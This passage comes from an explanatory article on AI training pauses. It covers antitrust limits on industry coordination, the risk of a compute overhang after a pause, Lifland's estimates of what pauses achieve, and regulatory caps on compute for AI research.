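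Antitrust law is a serious obstacle to a private pact but a minor one to a slowdown ordered by the government. Amodei acknowledges that some of the most useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. Companies can avoid much of the problem by acting separately, as Anthropic did with its 14-day wait. Congress could remove the rest by exempting specific safety agreements or by requiring the same wait of everyone, since companies that obey a law are not conspiring. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI says it wants to combine collective action among developers with government measures, and promises detailed proposals soon.

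### Would progress jump after a pause?

Chipmakers would keep making chips during a pause in training, and researchers would keep finding better methods. If the computing power available for the largest training runs grows fourfold a year, the first run after a six-month pause could be twice as large as the last one before it, and the first run after a two-year pause could be 16 times as large. Developers might then skip the intermediate models that would have revealed new dangers while those dangers were still manageable.

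A pause can achieve little if other work continues. Lifland estimates that delaying pretraining at Anthropic by six weeks would postpone dangerous abilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this figure is slightly too low. Anthropic's researchers would keep improving their methods during the delay, so the later run would use better ones.

Even if AI caught up completely after a pause, it would normally be no more advanced than it would have been without one, and safety researchers would have had the extra time. Progress would be less gradual, but regulators could preserve much of the gradual approach by raising the limit in steps. If the largest permitted training run doubled every three months while the available computing power kept doubling every six, companies would work through a 16-fold backlog in two years.

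Regulators could also prevent the backlog from forming. Lifland prefers a cap on the computing power companies use for AI research and development, which would slow both the search for better methods and the training of new models. Companies could still use the rest of their chips to serve customers. Inspectors would then have to distinguish research from customer use within the same data centre, which is easier to do on site than by satellite.
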